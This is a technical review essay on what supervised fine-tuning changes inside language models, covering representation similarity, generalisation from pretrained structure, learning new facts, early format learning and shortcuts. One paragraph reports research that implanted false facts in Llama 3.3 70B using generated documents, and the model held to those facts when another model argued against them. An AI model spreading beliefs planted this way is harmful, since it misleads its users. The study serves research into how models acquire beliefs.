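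Still, this study's choice of tasks makes it valuable, because earlier studies mostly used tasks the model could already do, where little new was needed. In small synthetic tasks, Jain and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning tends to build a "wrapper". Nuti and colleagues describe this as a small addition on top of abilities from pretraining, which further fine-tuning easily removes. Changed connections between stable components could be a larger-scale version of this wrapper.

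### Where the largest changes are

Zhao and colleagues compared Mistral 7B and four OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, before and after SFT. The fine-tuned versions had no later training other than SFT, which makes this one of the cleaner studies of a first round of SFT. The comparison used CKA, a measure that is high when texts that are similar to each other inside one model are also similar inside the other. In OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 of its 64 layers and then fell to about 0.94.

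The weights also changed most in the last layers, yet these were poor places to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo 2 model into five blocks and trained LoRA additions in different combinations of blocks, with about the same number of trainable parameters each time. On grade-school math, the best choice always included middle blocks:

| Model | All blocks | Best choice of middle blocks |
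|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 37.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 32% |

Training only the last block of the 1B model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all blocks. The middle-block figures are the best of several attempts, so the smaller gains may be partly luck. However, the poor results from training blocks at either end of the model also appear on other data.

Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks between base and fine-tuned models to see which ones matter, but the results are very weak evidence. Their example effects on MMLU were −0.1, −0.2 and +0.3 percentage points, all smaller than the standard error of a single score, which would be about 0.4 points even with all of the roughly 14,000 test questions.

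The LoRA results agree with those of Ye and colleagues, who used a different method. In both studies, the weights that fine-tuning changes most aren't the ones where changes help most. The last layers may change a lot simply because they are closest to the loss.

Fine-tuning can cause much larger changes. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained tiny models from scratch on Wikipedia text and then fine-tuned them to identify who did what to whom. For example, in "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is "the dog". CKA in the deeper layers fell to between 0.25 and 0.49.

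So did fine-tuning create this ability? To find out, Griffiths and Musolesi also froze the pretrained layers and trained only the word embeddings and a simple readout. As a baseline, they did the same with layers that had random weights. The scores are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer:

| Parameters, without embeddings | Random layers | Frozen pretrained layers | Full fine-tuning |
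|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Pretraining added 12 to 19 points, and full fine-tuning added another 8 to 21. Some of the information was present before fine-tuning, but in the two larger models fine-tuning added slightly more than pretraining.

The frozen test may overstate what pretraining provided, because the trainable embeddings can adapt to the task. In a stricter version, the researchers trained only the readout and the embedding of one separator token, and pretraining gave a statistically significant benefit only in the two larger models. The test may also understate what pretraining provided, because a simple readout misses information present in a more complicated form.

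Griffiths and Musolesi found a result similar to LASER's. Before fine-tuning, they deleted neurons that seemed to specialise in agents (the people or things that do something). After fine-tuning, this lowered the smallest model's score on questions about agents by 2.9 points and raised the largest model's by 14.4. Those figures come from single runs, but the trend from harm towards benefit also appeared in repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia models. So a component can clearly respond to something relevant and still hurt performance, which makes it harder to call a component noise just because a model does better without it.

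### Which changes are new structure

Any change to a network changes its existing weights, so "new" needs a definition. We can reasonably say fine-tuning has built new structure if we couldn't get the same effect by strengthening or weakening features and connections that already did something in the original model. Otherwise, the change is reweighting.

| Finding | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Less probability for filler words after fine-tuning | Reweighting, since the original model could already produce the answers |
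| Lower SAE similarity in Gemma 3 1B | Unclear, since the dictionary contains only old features |
| A permanent push towards the training topic | Reweighting, since the original model already represented the topic |
| Chat-only features that survive the crosscoder corrections | Probably new structure |
| Changed connections between the same components | Mostly reweighting, unless a connection had no effect before |
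| Better answers about who did what in tiny models | Some of each, in unknown proportions |

The clearest signs of reweighting come from models trained on a great deal of text, while the largest internal reorganisation comes from models with at most 57 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens. We would expect this if fine-tuning mainly builds what pretraining failed to provide. But the small models also had to learn an unfamiliar way of answering, by marking where the answer starts and ends, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

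Comparisons of features and circuits can also miss some of what a model learns. A fine-tuned model might store a new fact by adding a link from one name to one city, while using its existing features for people, places and dates. By the test above, that link is new structure if the original model had no connection between the two, but it would barely change a similarity score averaged over thousands of words.

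## Fine-tuning on what the pretrained model lacks

Fine-tuned models nearly always learn what is in their training data, even when they can't have learned it in pretraining. It is much less certain that they will generalize beyond that data. This depends partly on what the model already represents and partly on how varied the training examples are. A study of 278 tiny models shows the effect of existing representations unusually clearly, because the researchers knew exactly what a good representation would look like.

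### A map of cities

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained small transformers on geometric facts about 5,175 cities. The text consisted of seven kinds of statement, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which identified each city by a code and never gave its name or coordinates. To predict these statements well, a model has to build something like a map. All 278 models had the same design and data and differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and data order.

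SFT then taught the models a new task. Given four cities, they had to state, to within 10 degrees, the signed angle between the line from the first city to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The harder test combined cities from both groups in the same question.

The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. After SFT, the median model correctly answered 89% of new questions about a single group. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, compared with 6% for random guessing and 10% for always giving the most common angle. Yang and Park counted anything above 20.5% as real generalisation, and 216 of the 278 models did not exceed that threshold.

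A model could pass one test and fail the other if its map of the Americas were turned 40 degrees relative to its map of everywhere else. The angle between two lines in the Americas would still be right, because both lines turn together, but the angle between a line in Brazil and a line in India would be off by 40 degrees. The fine-tuning data never penalise this error.

Pretraining loss was a poor guide to which models would generalise. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models starting from almost exactly the same loss, and accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 8% to 45%. Chance differences during fine-tuning mattered much less than the pretraining run, which explained 74% of the variation in a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned ten times.

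### Supplying the missing map

Yang and Park next gave models the true coordinates by adding them to the internal states throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, it stayed at 17%, so the models needed the correct geometry and not just a consistent label for each city. (These runs used a slightly different setup, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the 278 models.)

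The models still needed the coordinates at test time and fell to chance or below without them, so the 90% is an upper bound. The result shows that SFT can teach the angle calculation to a model that has a shared map, but not that it can produce the map.

A more realistic test copied a good model's representation into a poor model, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\lVert h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta')\rVert^2$$

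Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $h_5$ is the internal state after the fifth of six layers, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the poor and good models. The penalty was applied first during some extra pretraining and then during SFT. Two poor models improved on mixed questions, one from 10% to 28% and the other from 8% to 27%.

Copying the good model's outputs instead of its internal states left both scores at 7%. The models already agreed on 81% of next tokens, so the outputs provided less training signal than the internal states, but even giving the outputs five times the weight raised the scores to only 10% or 11%. Two models can behave almost identically on pretraining text and still differ in how well they perform after SFT.

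The penalty was still needed during SFT. When Yang and Park dropped it after the extra pretraining, one model peaked at 20% and then fell to 13%, so ordinary fine-tuning undid some of the improvement.

They also pretrained models on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs exceeded 20.5%. Yang and Park then fine-tuned such models on all seven original kinds of statement, using cities from both groups. The two maps overlapped but did not become a single map, and none of 25 runs exceeded the limit. Copying in the representation from a model pretrained on mixed data raised one of these runs to 32%.

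This failure matters more than the first because here the training data did contain the missing relations. Models form a shared map when those relations are present from the start of pretraining, so the difficulty seems to be joining two maps that have already formed. However, this fine-tuning lasted only about a tenth as long as pretraining, so a longer run might have worked, and 25 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%.

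### How poor models fit the task anyway

Most models may have lacked a good map, yet they got 89% on questions about a single group. Yang and Park think these models reshaped their representations to fit the examples. Models whose weights changed more during SFT did tend to generalise worse (correlation −0.40), but the differences were small. In the layers that hold the map, the models that generalised well changed only 5% to 15% less than typical ones.

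The better evidence comes from changing the penalty's target. Yang and Park pulled each model's states towards its own recent states, which slowed any reshaping. Single-group accuracy, previously close to 89% for most models, now ranged from 10% to 86%. Models that could still learn the task also tended to do well on mixed questions, with a correlation of 0.67, up from 0.51. Many poor models apparently couldn't learn the task without distorting their maps.

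This suggests an easy check for anyone without test data from outside the training distribution. If a model can fit its training task only when its representations are free to change a lot, its good score is somewhat suspect. New structure is also not necessarily an improvement. The poor models changed their representations more than the good ones and benefited less, and some of the word patterns that emerge late in fine-tuning could be changes of this kind.

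### How far the tiny models carry

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small language models whose developers had pretrained each one ten times with different seeds. The fine-tuning text gave the city where each of 400 invented people lived and the country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also gave the country directly. Yang and Park then tested the models on the countries of the other 160, which required combining two new facts.

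After ordinary SFT, the ten 160M models scored 21–32% and the ten 410M models scored 30–54%, compared with 5% for guessing, so SFT did teach something that held beyond the examples. Copying a stronger model's states near the top of the network raised the weakest 160M model from 22% to 40%, while pulling it towards its own original states raised it to only 26%. Copying states in the deep layers raised one weak 410M model from 28% to 47–56% and another from 37% to 48–55%. Copying early layers didn't help.

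The stronger models were frozen pretrained models that had never seen the invented people, so they can't have passed on facts about them. They must have passed on a more useful way of representing text about those people.

It's unclear whether large models differ from seed to seed as much as the tiny ones did. A large model's training data mentions the same places in many contexts, so the model probably seldom ends up with two unconnected representations of familiar things, though it may for rare subjects. Yang and Park also couldn't find a property of the representation that reliably predicts success. Measures of its geometry barely correlated with the outcome, and their best predictor missed about half of the good models.

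Results from larger models support a narrower claim, that SFT generalises using structure already present in the pretrained representation. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) fine-tuned eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on new facts based on existing knowledge. For example, they replaced each continent with a random animal and trained a model to match Paris with "crab". If the model then answered "crab" for Munich, it had used its existing knowledge that both cities are in Europe.

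Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but generalisation varied greatly among 70 such relations. The best predictor of generalisation was how well a linear probe could read the original answer (here, the continent) from the pretrained model's internal state. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the model's ability to recall the original answer. A model can therefore state a fact correctly before fine-tuning and still be unable to use it to generalise afterwards.

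Probing and fine-tuning with animal labels pose much the same problem, which helps explain the high correlation. The probe learns from some cities to classify others, using the model's existing features. The result suggests that SFT behaved much like fitting a simple classifier to those features, even though it could change every weight.

### New facts and damage to old ones

The animal labels generalise because they follow a pattern. Most new facts have no such pattern, so learning where one village is doesn't help a model locate another. Researchers have mainly studied how well models learn these facts and what happens to the knowledge they already had.

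Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions. They called a fact unknown if the original model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it did so. A simple formula fitted the results well:

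$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has fitted, and $u$ is the share made up of unknown facts it has fitted. For a half-and-half dataset, the formula gives 40.6% for a model that has fitted only the known facts and 36.4% for one that has fitted everything. Training on unknown facts alone was much worse. After 50 epochs, accuracy on facts the original model had reliably known was 56%, compared with 96% when training stopped early.

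Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining and that SFT mainly teaches them to use it. Later work confirms the damage but weakens that conclusion. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned newer models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

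| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known facts left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 95% | 78% |
| SFT of the attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| SFT with a penalty on changed outputs | at least 93% | 91% |
| SFT on known facts only | – | 96% |

The penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a copy saved after one epoch of training on the known facts. With this penalty, the model learned nearly all the new facts and kept most of the old ones, so the damage is largely avoidable.

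To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 percentage points, and the codes by at most 4. They explain this by treating the model's factual memory as a matrix that links subjects to answers. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

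$$\Delta s_y=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ are the model's representations of the two subjects, $u_y$ is the output direction for $y$, $u_a$ the direction for the new fact's answer, $\bar u$ the average direction the model currently predicts, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similarly the model represents the two places. Random codes resemble real places less, so they do less harm.

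The codes are also clear evidence that SFT can store new information. If the countries were assigned at random from a list of about 200, a million facts contain about 7.6 million bits that the pretrained model can't have had. The model learned all the facts, even though they contained no pattern to generalise.

SFT on facts can also damage other abilities. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) found that it lowered scores on instruction-following, reasoning and coding tests by an average of 35 points. The fine-tuned models' answers were at most half as long as before, and the answers whose length had changed most failed most often. Training the models to stay close to their own earlier answers to general instructions cut the average decline from 28.1 to 2.4 points across six settings, and they learned the facts just as well. Much of the decline therefore probably came from answering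 too briefly rather than from losing the underlying skills.

### Facts a model can recall but not use

A stored fact is of little use if a model can retrieve it from only one phrasing. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of Pythia-410M on the same 1,000 invented capitals, always written as "The capital of X is Y." Before that, one copy had been trained on 1,000 other capitals in the same form, and the second on those other capitals in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies were then tested with a list format, "- Capital of X:", that had not appeared in either one's training.

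In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can combine new facts. They taught facts from biomedical and academic databases to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For example, a model learned that a certain protein is expressed in the embryo and that a certain drug targets it. The model then had to name a drug that targets proteins expressed in the embryo.

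| Training | Test resembling the training | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Angles within one group of cities | 89% (median) | 7–50%, mixed groups |
| Separate biomedical or academic facts | 97–100% | 5–18%, two facts combined |
| Capitals, after practice with statements only | 99.5% | 0%, list format |
| Capitals, after practice with five forms | 99.7% | 97.7%, list format |

The last two rows differ only in what the models had practised beforehand. Practice with currencies instead of capitals gave 90%, and even practice with wrong capitals gave 64%. SFT can evidently teach a way of retrieving facts that extends to facts learned later. However, the models reached only 17% and 23% on two test formats that shared no pair of consecutive tokens with the practised ones.

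The copy that scored 0% had stored the capitals. Jang and colleagues took its internal state just before the answer in the statement form and inserted that state into the list form, which raised accuracy to 96%. Training four times as long on statements left accuracy at 0%.

Dai and colleagues also found that stored information wasn't reaching the right layer. When they copied the representation of a name from one layer to another within the same model, which added no information, accuracy on combined facts rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. They chose the most effective layers for this test, so the gains are an upper bound, and accuracy still never exceeded 54%. Some of the remaining errors may come from questions with more than one correct answer. Many proteins are expressed in the embryo, for example, so a model could name a correct drug that doesn't match the expected answer.

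*The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews other studies, which found that training on "A is B" doesn't teach a model that "B is A". In all these failures, the training set presented each fact in one or a few fixed ways.

More varied data can work much better. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by fine-tuning it on 40,000 generated documents about each one, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. After training on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F, the model used that temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and it took the temperature into account when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually kept to the implanted facts when another model argued against them. Facts that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity, were much more fragile.

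Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a major reason for this success. But they trained on whole documents, as in pretraining, rather than on answers to prompts. The result shows what further training can do to a finished chat model when there is a lot of data for a single fact. We shouldn't expect the same from an ordinary SFT dataset, which might mention the fact once.

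### New languages and algorithms

Some of the clearest successes of SFT proper are in teaching languages. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-9B to translate eight constructed languages, with more than 20,000 sentence pairs for each. They tested the model on sentences held out of training and found that it had learned all eight.

How the model learned each language depended on what it had already learned in pretraining. Interlingua borrows most of its words from European languages, and the model's score started fairly high and improved smoothly. Klingon and Quenya have largely invented vocabularies. With about 40,000 and 29,000 sentence pairs, respectively, the model made little progress over the first 16,000 training tokens and then improved steeply. Donoway and colleagues' slang example predicts this kind of delay when training teaches something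 new.

Low-resource languages offer another test. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compares the usual SFT loss, $-\log p$, with a loss of $-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Since

$$\nabla(-p)=p\,\nabla(-\log p),$$

the second loss scales each token's update by how likely the model already thought the token was. A token with a probability of 1% gets a hundredth of the usual update. If SFT only had to strengthen what the model already leaned towards, this should do little harm. But in all seven languages tested, including Yoruba and Zulu, the usual loss did substantially better with both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Where a model knows little, it has to learn from the tokens that surprise it.

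The same kind of training may not help when a model already knows a language well. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on German or Thai translations brought no consistent improvement and made some translation directions worse.

SFT can also fail when the pretrained model lacks too much of what the task requires. *It's All About In-Context Learning!* (2025) reports that small-scale fine-tuning is generally ineffective when both a language and its script are rare or missing in the pretraining data and the tokenizer. For such languages, developers often do more pretraining before SFT. The Tibetan model in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), for instance, was pretrained further and then fine-tuned on 50,000 examples.

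Algorithms are a stricter test because a model that has learned the rule should be able to apply it to longer inputs. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), fine-tuned models often fitted the training data without learning the rule. In tasks such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, they stayed close to chance on inputs of length 100.

Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, got better results by putting the rule in the prompt, usually as a short program, and training models to write out each step. They first fine-tuned Qwen models on about 310,000 examples from 76 tasks, with input lengths up to 15. They then fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples of each new task, with lengths from 1 to 5, and tested them on lengths from 6 to 30. These models did significantly better on the longer inputs than models fine-tuned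 only on the new task. They had learned to follow a written procedure for more steps than the new task's examples required, which is easier than working out the procedure from its results.

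## What improves in the first steps of fine-tuning

Klingon and rule-following took a lot of training, but on simpler tasks a model often improves within the first few hundred steps. At least four things could cause such an early gain:

| Explanation | Example in the emotion task | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable patterns fade | "Job" stops counting towards "neutral" | Accuracy rises most on comments where such patterns misled the model |
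| The model learns the format | Every answer starts with one of the 28 labels | Training on shuffled labels produces much the same early drop in loss |
| Probabilities are rescaled | The model becomes more confident in general | Its favourite label for each comment stays the same |
| Task features get stronger | Complaints count for more relative to polite words | The model ranks the labels better, and shuffled labels don't have this effect |

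The early drop in interactions and the early drift in SAE features fit all four, so we need other evidence to choose between them.

### Learning to answer with a label

Suppose an untuned chat model starts its answer with an emotion label only 5% of the time and otherwise writes something like "The emotion". When it does start with a label, it picks "annoyance" 20% of the time. The probability that the first token is "annoyance" is then 1%, which gives a log-odds score of −4.6 and a loss of 4.6. If fine-tuning teaches the model only to start with a label, without changing how it classifies the comment, the probability rises to 20%, the score rises to −1.4 and the loss falls to 1.6.

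A model that ignored the comment and gave every label equal probability would have a loss of only 3.3. A large early drop in loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about emotions.

Format learning can also change the interactions. Let $q(T)$ be the probability that the answer starts with any label when the words in $T$ are visible, and $r(T)$ the probability of "annoyance" among the labels. The model gives "annoyance" a probability of $q(T)\,r(T)$. Here is a made-up example in which fine-tuning raises $q$ to 100% and leaves $r$ alone:

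| Visible words | $q$ before | $r$, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 4% | −7.13 | −3.18 |
| "broken" | 10% | 10% | −4.60 | −2.20 |
| "again" | 3% | 4% | −6.72 | −3.18 |
| Both | 5% | 20% | −4.60 | −1.39 |
| **AND effect of the pair** | | | **−0.41** | **+0.81** |

The pair seems to change from a misleading pattern into a helpful one, although how the model classifies the emotion hasn't changed. As long as the probabilities are small, the log-odds are close to $\log q+\log r$, so each interaction is roughly the sum of a format effect and an emotion effect. The format effects vanish once the model always starts with a label, which could look like denoising.

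Zhang and colleagues could check for this by computing the interactions from $r$ instead of the full probability. If the complicated patterns still disappeared early, format learning couldn't be the reason.

Direct evidence indicates that the first updates are mostly about format. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a pretrained model with 13 billion parameters, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. They calculated the gradient, which gives the direction of the weight update, for the same examples with the real labels and with shuffled ones. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was almost 1 before the first step and about 0.2 after 400 steps.

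So at the start, the model would have moved in nearly the same direction if the labels had been random. Some task learning could still have begun immediately, since a cosine of 0.99 leaves a perpendicular component about 14% as long as the whole gradient. The format was also probably less familiar to mT5 than it would be to a chat model with the list of labels in its prompt.

After 300 steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, even though each prompt included an example of a normal answer. After 500 steps, it did so for more than 99% of translation requests. Early fine-tuning had suppressed useful behaviour, so what it suppresses isn't always noise.

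Studies of other tasks also find that models learn format and style quickly. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that improvement in format and style levels off after about 100 examples. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that SFT mainly changes how models write out step-by-step solutions and has less effect on their ability to predict the answer directly. However, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found that models learn facts steadily but slowly.

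### Becoming more confident

Rescaling a model's log-probabilities can lower the loss without the model learning anything about emotions or format. Suppose a model that already answers with labels gives "annoyance" 40%, "anger" 30% and "disappointment" 30%. Doubling the log-probabilities and making the resulting probabilities sum to one gives 47%, 26% and 26%. The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.75 if "annoyance" is correct, but rises from 1.20 to 1.33 if "anger" is correct. Greater confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the model was underconfident.

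The most likely label is the same before and after. But if we sample answers according to their probabilities, as chat systems often do, the model outputs "annoyance" more often, and its measured accuracy can rise. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) describes something similar over longer training. As SFT continued, the models solved more problems on a single attempt and came to assign almost all the probability to one continuation. This is consistent with rescaling, but the models could also have improved at the task.

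A simple baseline would account for both format and confidence. Researchers could multiply the untuned model's scores for all 28 labels by a single number, then add a fixed offset to each label's score to reflect how common that label is. They would fit these 29 numbers on the training data. Only improvement beyond this baseline would require a change in how the model processes comments.

### How one update changes other answers

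Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain how training on one example changes a model's answers to others. Suppose the model takes one step on prompt $x_u$ with the correct answer $y_u$. For answers of a single token, the log-probabilities for another prompt $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;A(x_o)\;K(x_o,x_u)\;G(x_u,y_u)$$

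where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\pi$ the model's probabilities.

- $G=\pi(\cdot\mid x_u)-y_u$ is the prediction gap. It is the model's probability for each token, minus one for the correct token.
- $K$ measures how strongly an update on $x_u$ affects the scores for $x_o$. It is large when the model processes the two prompts in similar ways.
- $A=I-\mathbf{1}\pi^\top(\cdot\mid x_o)$ keeps the probabilities summing to one, by subtracting the average change in the scores.

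For longer answers, the formula adds up the influence of every token in the training answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids this by analyzing only the first token, the same token the interaction study scores.

Suppose the model trains on an annoyed comment, and we observe the effect on another comment that expresses admiration. To keep the example simple, we assume three possible first tokens and set $\eta K$ to 0.1 for each token's effect on itself and zero for its effect on the others.

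| First token | Annoyed comment, early | Admiring comment, early | Change in log-probability, early | Annoyed comment, later | Admiring comment, later | Change in log-probability, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "annoyance" | 2% | 1% | +0.187 | 60% | 30% | +0.055 |
| "admiration" | 3% | 4% | +0.086 | 39% | 69% | −0.024 |
| "The" | 95% | 95% | −0.006 | 1% | 1% | +0.014 |

Early in fine-tuning, training on the annoyed comment makes the correct answer to the admiring one more likely. This benefit comes from learning the format, since the update mostly lowers the score of "The", which makes both labels more likely. Once the model has learned the format, training on the same example makes "admiration" less likely.

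Ren and Sutherland saw a similar rise and fall in practice. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 conversations, with four examples per step, and measured the probability of various answers every 25 steps:

| Answer measured | Change during SFT |
|---|---|
| The training answer | Rises throughout |
| A rephrased version of it | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A worse answer to the same question | Rises slightly, then falls |
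| The training answer with its words shuffled | Falls throughout |
| The training answer to a different question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |

They attribute the reversal to the shrinking prediction gap. As the model gets better at the training answer, training raises the probability of similar answers less, until the decrease caused by probabilities having to sum to one is larger. But in the formula a smaller $G$ reduces both effects equally, so shrinking alone can't turn a rise into a fall. The direction of $G$, or one of the other terms, also has to change. In the example above, $G$ first points away from "The" and later away from "admiration".

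The last row of the table could explain some wrong answers after SFT. As a model trains on many question-and-answer pairs, its answers to those questions improve, but it also becomes more likely to give one question's answer to a different question.

Ren and Sutherland also test the theory's assumption that the relative influence of different examples stays fairly stable during training. The theory doesn't depend on whether a pattern is reliable. A pattern fades if it causes errors on the training examples or if the updates happen to weaken it.

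### When fine-tuning removes a bad pattern

Suppose, for example, that an untuned model already links the name of the delivery company from the first section to annoyance. If some training comments praise the company, the link causes errors, which SFT can reduce by weakening it. Little in the training data would correct the link if no comment mentions the company.

*LEVI* (2024) uses a linear model to illustrate how even clean fine-tuning data can leave a bad pattern from pretraining in place. The model's score is a weighted sum of features, and each weight's update is proportional to the value of its feature. If a misleading feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. A language model's weights affect many patterns at once, so fine-tuning might still remove the bad one, but we can't count on that.

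A method that only removes neurons provides some support for denoising. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used a few examples to find the neurons that contributed most to a model's answers on multiple-choice tasks. It then deleted selected ones from a single layer, on the theory that they supported tricks specific to one dataset. These deletions alone adapted the models effectively.

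So suppressing part of a model can improve its answers, as LASER also showed. Ordinary SFT can strengthen some neurons while weakening others, and we can't tell from this experiment which change produces the early gains of SFT.

### Why models may learn shortcuts first

Networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. This is a problem for the denoising view because many shortcuts are simple. *Position* (2026), a review of research on training dynamics, describes networks that first learned differences between averages, then relationships between pairs of variables, and later more complicated statistics. Early in pretraining, language models likewise learn which word tends to follow another. *Position* notes that simple patterns may also be more common in the data, in which case frequency would explain the order.

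Negation is one example. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested versions of OLMo 2 from different points in pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply before recovering, which suggests that the model had learned to give the answer that would be right without "not". Laubrock's OLMo 2 experiments suggest that SFT can correct some of the remaining errors.

Whether a shortcut comes first depends on its strength as well as its simplicity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the shortcut is learned faster at the start if

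$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the real feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the shortcut points to the correct label. If the shortcut is right in 90% of examples and wrong in 10%, its net effect is 80% of its strength (90% minus 10%), so it must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the real feature to be learned faster.

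The amount of data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the errors it leaves. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per example, while the real rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 2,475 examples, after which the real rule does. In the paper's experiments on partly artificial data, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. The theory concerns additional examples, so it doesn't imply that repeating the same ones for 30 epochs would help.

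A pretrained model's use of a feature depends on how simple that feature has become by the end of pretraining. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model's use of a shortcut depends on how easily the model can extract the real feature compared with the shortcut, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

They first tested this on small networks that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was to check whether the sequence contained a 2. When the real rule was to check for a 1, which is equally easy to detect, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough to stop the network using the shortcut. When the real rule was to check whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut.

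Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5, to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and found the same relationship across 20 datasets. They note that they haven't shown that it is causal. Still, the relationship suggests how SFT could use good features early, since pretraining may already have made them as easy to extract as the shortcuts.

### A planted shortcut is different from "noise"

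Researchers plant a shortcut by building a dataset in which an irrelevant cue predicts the answer. They know the cue is misleading because they chose it, and they can test whether a model uses it by reversing the relationship between the cue and the answer. Zhang and colleagues classify an interaction as noise because of its order, its cancellation and its absence from a second model, but they don't test whether it causes errors on new data.

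A shortcut can look reliable by these criteria. A strong link between "delivery" and "annoyance" would be simple and wouldn't cancel out, and a second model trained on the same data would probably learn it too. Some of the few "reliable" interactions that appear early in the fine-tuning runs could be such shortcuts.

*UNMASK* (2026) uses a better test for shortcuts. Among examples whose correct label differs from the cue's label, it compares how often the model gives the cue's label when the cue is present and when it is absent. For instance, if a model says "annoyance" for 30% of non-annoyed comments that mention a delivery and for 5% of other non-annoyed comments, it probably relies on that cue. The result could also reflect other differences between the comments, so *UNMASK* uses this test only to choose cues for experiments that change the text.

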